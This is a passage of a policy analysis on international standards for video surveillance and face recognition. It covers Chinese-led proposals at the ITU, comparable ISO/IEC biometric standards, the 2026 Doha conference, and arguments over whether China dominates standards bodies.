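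The EU took a third view in June 2026, when its governments agreed on their position for the ITU's conference in Doha. They supported the agency's work on AI as long as it stayed within its mandate and did not duplicate work elsewhere, and they referred to the EU's AI Act as a framework to build on. They also encouraged technical standards that preserve privacy. The European Commission had found privacy protection missing from the face-recognition draft. The Council of the EU opposed any substantive revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that some states wanted to reopen.

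### The 2026 conference in Doha

The conference ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Seizo Onoe of Japan heads the standardization sector, and a Bahraini, a Frenchman and an Estonian hold the other senior posts. China won seats on the 48-member council, which controls the budget, and on the board that interprets the radio regulations.

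Fiona Alexander, a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of the internet's naming system, saw the elections as a victory for an open internet. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) wrote that the United States had largely prevailed and that overt battles over internet governance between democracies and authoritarian states appeared to be fading. She wrote before the conference ended and had spent years on one side of the dispute. Still, the lack of a challenger suggests that China saw little to gain from a contest it would probably lose.

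The states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to support the development of international standards for it. Gibson reported that they also agreed to help developing countries build the necessary skills and to advance AI-enabled smart cities in urban, rural and remote areas. More engineers in developing countries could reduce the dependence that Wingfield described, because their governments would be better able to judge draft standards themselves. The smart-city programme, meanwhile, keeps the ITU active in the field where Chinese members submit many of the proposals.

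It is harder to tell how far the states settled their older disagreements. Before the conference, members had submitted proposals on the ITU's role in internet addresses, the security of the domain name system and the reopening of the telecommunications treaty. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain what became of them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal outcome. The ITU posted a provisional version on the last day, but only authorised users can open it.

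## The view that this was ordinary standards work

A defender of the Chinese proposals can accept that the companies wanted to sell equipment and still consider their conduct ordinary. Companies everywhere promote standards that suit their own designs, and any sector member of the ITU may propose one. The Chinese companies used the approval route that the ITU's rules assign to most technical texts, and other members stopped one draft that they found unacceptable.

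Rühlig, a critic of China's approach, concedes part of this argument. He told the US commission that standard-setting has always been more competitive than its cooperative ideal suggests. He quoted an expert who urged national specialists to reach the international bodies before their foreign rivals, because the first to propose a standard will probably succeed. Teleanu adds that clever tactics have limits, since buyers may ignore a poor standard. Buyers are a weaker check on surveillance standards, because the buyer is often a government and the people on camera have no say in the purchase.

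### Surveillance at Study Group 16 before the leak

Study Group 16 was working on video surveillance more than eleven years before the Financial Times article. In April 2008 it received *Proposed update on requirements and services description for visual surveillance* (2008) from the equipment maker ZTE and China's Ministry of Information Industry. The text apparently became Recommendation F.743, which has almost the same title and whose first edition ITU dates to December 2009. F.743.1, which followed in April 2015, covers systems that identify "specific objects, behaviours or attributes" in video and turn them into structured data, according to the summary in ITU (2015). The face-recognition draft applied the same idea to faces.

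The ITU was open about the commercial purpose. Each study group divides its work into standing assignments called Questions. The Question on surveillance, *Intelligent visual systems and services*, gives the industry's need for standards as the reason for the work and cites a forecast that the market would grow from $36.9 billion in 2018 to $68.3 billion in 2023.

Some critics thought China Telecom had taken face recognition to a multimedia group to avoid attention. Participants in standards work told Teleanu that the group had handled surveillance for years and would naturally take up new techniques as they appeared. The record supports their account, though privacy specialists may still not have known to look there.

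### The 33 surveillance items

In her December 2021 study, Teleanu found 33 ITU-T work items from the 2017–2020 study period with "surveillance" in the title. They were led by editors from Chinese organisations, including China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei, ZTE, Dahua and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Most of the items belonged to Study Group 16. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, was still studying 16 and had discontinued two: the face-recognition draft and a text on connecting video surveillance with telepresence, a form of video conferencing.

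A title search is a rough method. It misses the smart street-light standard, which reportedly allowed video monitoring but doesn't mention this in its title. It also picks up texts on communication protocols that have little to do with identifying people.

The count shows that the face-recognition draft was part of a large, routine programme, but it gives less support to the argument that consensus protects everyone. Of the 17 items that had reached an outcome, 15 passed, and the telepresence text may have lapsed for lack of interest. Outright rejection was rare, though members' comments may have improved some of the 15 that passed.

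### What approved standards already allowed

One of the approved texts, F.743.7, covers searching large collections of video. The study group gave consent on 29 March 2019 under AAP, the faster approval route, and approval followed on 14 May, according to ITU's *Requirements for big data enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019). Those 46 days included a four-week comment period, which left little time for a dispute.

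The ITU reprinted the text in its collection *Big data*. In one example, an operator submits a picture of a "target person" and searches for matches by face, body features or clothing colour. The numbered requirements refer to "objects" rather than faces, but a system must be able to search for these objects across many cameras and find events such as people gathering. The text recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to retrieve the past and current movements of people and vehicles. Its list of contents, also in *Big data*, includes security requirements but not privacy.

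ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019) records that the second edition of F.743 was approved on 29 November 2019. That was two days before the Financial Times published its article. Teleanu found that, under this edition, a surveillance system "can optionally provide" face identification, number-plate identification and the tracking of moving targets.

The opponents of the face-recognition draft therefore achieved less than it seemed. They stopped a text that included fields for race and skin colour and the matching of whole libraries of faces, but a ministry that wanted a UN standard for searching video by face could already cite F.743.7. Defenders can argue from this that the draft was a small step from accepted practice, though critics can reply that the earlier texts should have received the same scrutiny.

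### The surveillance standards from 2021 to 2026

Work on surveillance continued after the face-recognition draft ended. ITU reported that at the April 2021 meeting the experts responsible for the subject reviewed 16 contributions and completed other texts, including F.743.12. China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei also submitted *Propose to initiate a new work item F.IVS-ISC* (2021) to the meeting, on cameras that analyse their own pictures.

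That proposal became F.743.19, according to the listing for ITU's *Requirements for intelligent surveillance camera in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022). According to its summary, F.743.19 grades cameras by functions that include detecting targets, extracting their features and identifying behaviour. The summary doesn't mention faces, though these functions could apply to them.

Other Recommendations from the same programme include:

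- March 2022: H.626.5, ITU's *Architecture for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022).
- December 2022: F.743.18, ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance cameras* (2022). IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G. An earlier draft on such cameras described identifying drivers and preventing them from driving while tired.
- December 2022: F.743.22, ITU's *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* (2022). H.627.4, described in ITU (2025), added the protocols in December 2025.
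- February 2024: H.626.6, ITU's *Architecture for big data application in video surveillance systems* (2024).
- January 2025: F.743.27, ITU's *Requirements and framework of intelligent video surveillance platform for power grid infrastructure* (2025).
- March 2025: F.743.29, ITU's *Requirements and framework of model generalization system in intelligent video surveillance* (2025), on AI models that work poorly when moved from one setting to another.
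- March 2025: F.743.30, ITU's *Architecture for cloud computing platforms supporting a video surveillance system* (2025).

None of these titles mentions face recognition or privacy. The contents list of F.743.27, in ITU's *Requirements and framework of intelligent video surveillance platform for power grid infrastructure* (2025), has no privacy clause. F.743.29 has a clause on evaluation and security, which might cover privacy. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* lists "security and privacy aspects" among the subjects for Study Group 21 to consider. That group took over Study Group 16's work in 2025, and the old group's list included the same words.

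Privacy risk does not easily explain the choice of approval route either. The power-grid text went through TAP, the stricter route, according to ITU, while F.743.29, which covers AI for surveillance in general, went through AAP.

By 2026 much of the new work concerned machines rather than people. In July, Study Group 21 consented to texts on inspecting electrical substations, solar farms and underground cable channels, and to one on digital models for video surveillance systems, according to ITU (2026). It dropped a draft protocol for point-to-point video surveillance. The backers were still mostly Chinese. China Unicom, China Telecom and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the supporters of ITU's *Requirements for intelligent visual system deployment on industrial production line*. The electricity company State Grid supplied editors for new items on wind farms and on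 testing a type of camera. State Grid's interest may explain the change of subject just as well as the earlier controversy does.

### Biometric standards at ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC were also writing standards for face recognition in surveillance. In May 2019, the month F.743.7 passed, they published ISO/IEC 30137-1, *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. Many of its uses resemble those in China Telecom's draft. A system might alert staff when someone on a watchlist appears, search recordings after a crime, or recognise customers due preferential service. An operator can add a face to a watchlist after seeing how the person behaves. The standard also has information on identifying someone who appears on several cameras and on estimating gender and age, but its examples do not include race or skin colour.

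Unlike the ITU draft, the ISO/IEC standard discusses safeguards. Its scope includes the need for "robust governance processes" to check that privacy and data-protection measures, such as recognisable signs, work. But the annex on societal considerations is only informative, so an operator can ignore it and still follow the standard. The second edition, *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* (2024), kept the passage on governance and made only minor changes, such as replacing "black list" with "block list".

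ISO/IEC 9868, *Design, development, use and maintenance of biometric identification systems*, published in February 2025, applies to systems that identify people who take no deliberate part in the process and may not know about it. It has clauses on privacy, human oversight, differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and third-party testing before deployment. These clauses address several of the objections to China Telecom's draft and weaken the argument that safeguards are beyond the scope of a technical standard.

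The European Commission initiated ISO/IEC 9868 to support the EU's AI Act, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37's *SC 37 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The drafters could therefore work from legislation that classed such systems as high-risk. That legislation did not exist when China Telecom proposed its draft. They produced ten working drafts in about 18 months and finished in 24 months, four times faster than usual, even though the standard covers safeguards in detail.

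The same committee, SC 37, wrote both standards. It dates from 2002, when governments wanted biometric travel documents after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to the final draft of the revised surveillance standard, ISO/IEC's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* (2023). SC 37 has 33 participating national members, though only 17 attended the January 2025 plenary, and one of its six working groups deals with societal questions. China is a member. In 2021 it took part in all 22 subcommittees of the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology but held none of the secretariats, according to Teleanu.

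She also warns that SC 37's standards, more than 100 at the time, could serve surveillance and raise some of the same problems as the Chinese draft. She thinks that draft probably drew so much attention because of the geopolitical context. The comparison supports her in that the draft's subject was normal for a standards body, but its contents were less so, since even the weak 2019 standard from ISO and the IEC mentioned privacy.

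### Rewards, delegations and chairs

Critics reply that Chinese companies can follow every rule and still have an advantage, because the state organises and encourages their work. Rühlig says the state controlled Chinese standards before reforms began in 2015. He calls the present system "state-centric", with a larger role for companies but with standards still a tool of industrial policy. In 2020 Shu Yinbiao, a senior Chinese standards official who was then president of the IEC, said that influence over international standards reflects national power. Other governments also pay for standards work. The United States planned to spend $1.24 billion in 2023 on its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research and promotes American standards.

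China offers incentives for contributions to international standards bodies, and according to Teleanu, these seem to encourage quantity over quality. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, complained in 2020 that low-quality Chinese proposals took time away from serious ones. Chinese members made 3,021 written contributions to three ITU-T study groups between 2009 and 2020, ahead of South Korea's 2,164.

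Teleanu's interviewees disagreed about the quality of Chinese proposals. Some said the proposals addressed no real problem, while others said they had improved as China trained its delegates. Other countries also submit weak proposals, but their backers reportedly withdraw them more readily. Teleanu interviewed 27 experts, all anonymously, but could not get interviews with Chinese participants, so this evidence is one-sided. It also concerns standards work in general, and nobody has published an assessment of the quality of the 15 approved surveillance texts.

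Large delegations matter less where a group works by consensus, as the failure of New IP showed. They still help build coalitions, since a company with people in many groups can trade more favours. Chinese companies also reportedly hire Western standards experts as advisers, which may improve their proposals or lend them credibility. But EU countries also often act as a bloc, and American participants used to complain that Europeans were capturing standards bodies this way.

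Company employees chairing meetings is harder to defend as ordinary standards work. Teleanu heard anecdotes about chairs pushing proposals through, but was also told that people of all nationalities had long done this. In December 2020, a China Telecom employee chaired a meeting that considered the company's own draft, which is a documented conflict of interest, though the draft still failed.

Similar overlaps in roles still occur. In May 2026 a working party of Study Group 21 met in Spain, with 55 participants from nine countries, 41 of whom attended online. The meeting accepted six new items on visual systems (ITU, 2026). A China Telecom employee is an editor of all six. She was also the rapporteur for the subject and co-chaired the meeting with a representative of Nokia. The record contains no complaint, and two of the items are joint work with the JPEG image-standards group and have European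 co-editors. Still, a proposal gets less independent examination when the same person edits it, leads the expert group and helps run the meeting that accepts it.

### Dominance or absence

Both sides cite figures on who holds positions at ITU-T. Teleanu counted the chairs, vice-chairs and rapporteurs in study groups and their working parties in two periods:

| Country | 2001–2004 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
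| China | 4 | 114 |
| United States | 82 | 21 |
| South Korea | 11 | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 11 |

Critics cite the first row as evidence of a campaign for control. Defenders cite the second and fourth, along with reports that Western companies had reduced their participation and left a gap. Neither explanation is enough alone. The United States and the United Kingdom together lost 86 positions while China gained 110, so China must have done more than replace those two. South Korea's rise suggests that part of the change reflects the growth of Asia's technology industry.

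Percentages are even more open to opposing interpretations. If Chinese companies submit 50 of a group's 200 contributions, their share is 25 per cent. If everyone else then cuts their contributions from 150 to 50, the Chinese share doubles to 50 per cent, although Chinese companies still submit 50. In March 2021 the study group on future networks received 142 contributions, 56 per cent from China and 35 per cent from South Korea, which left about 13 from the rest of the world. An American company could call this Chinese dominance, and a Chinese company could reply that the American company had contributed little.

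China's role in standards-setting also varies by organisation. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, Americans held 56 per cent of working-group chairs in 2021 and Chinese participants held 3 per cent. At ISO, China held about 9 per cent of committee secretariats, behind Germany, the United States, Japan, France and the United Kingdom.

AAP treats silence as agreement, so a surveillance standard can pass because other members are absent, even if its supporters don't dominate the process. When 25 governments and the European Commission paid attention to the face-recognition draft, its supporters couldn't get it through, regardless of who was chairing. F.743.7, by contrast, became a standard in under seven weeks. Reading every draft closely enough to catch the next problem would take a large staff. At its July 2026 meeting alone, Study Group 21 accepted 63 new work items and gave consent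 to 46 texts under AAP.
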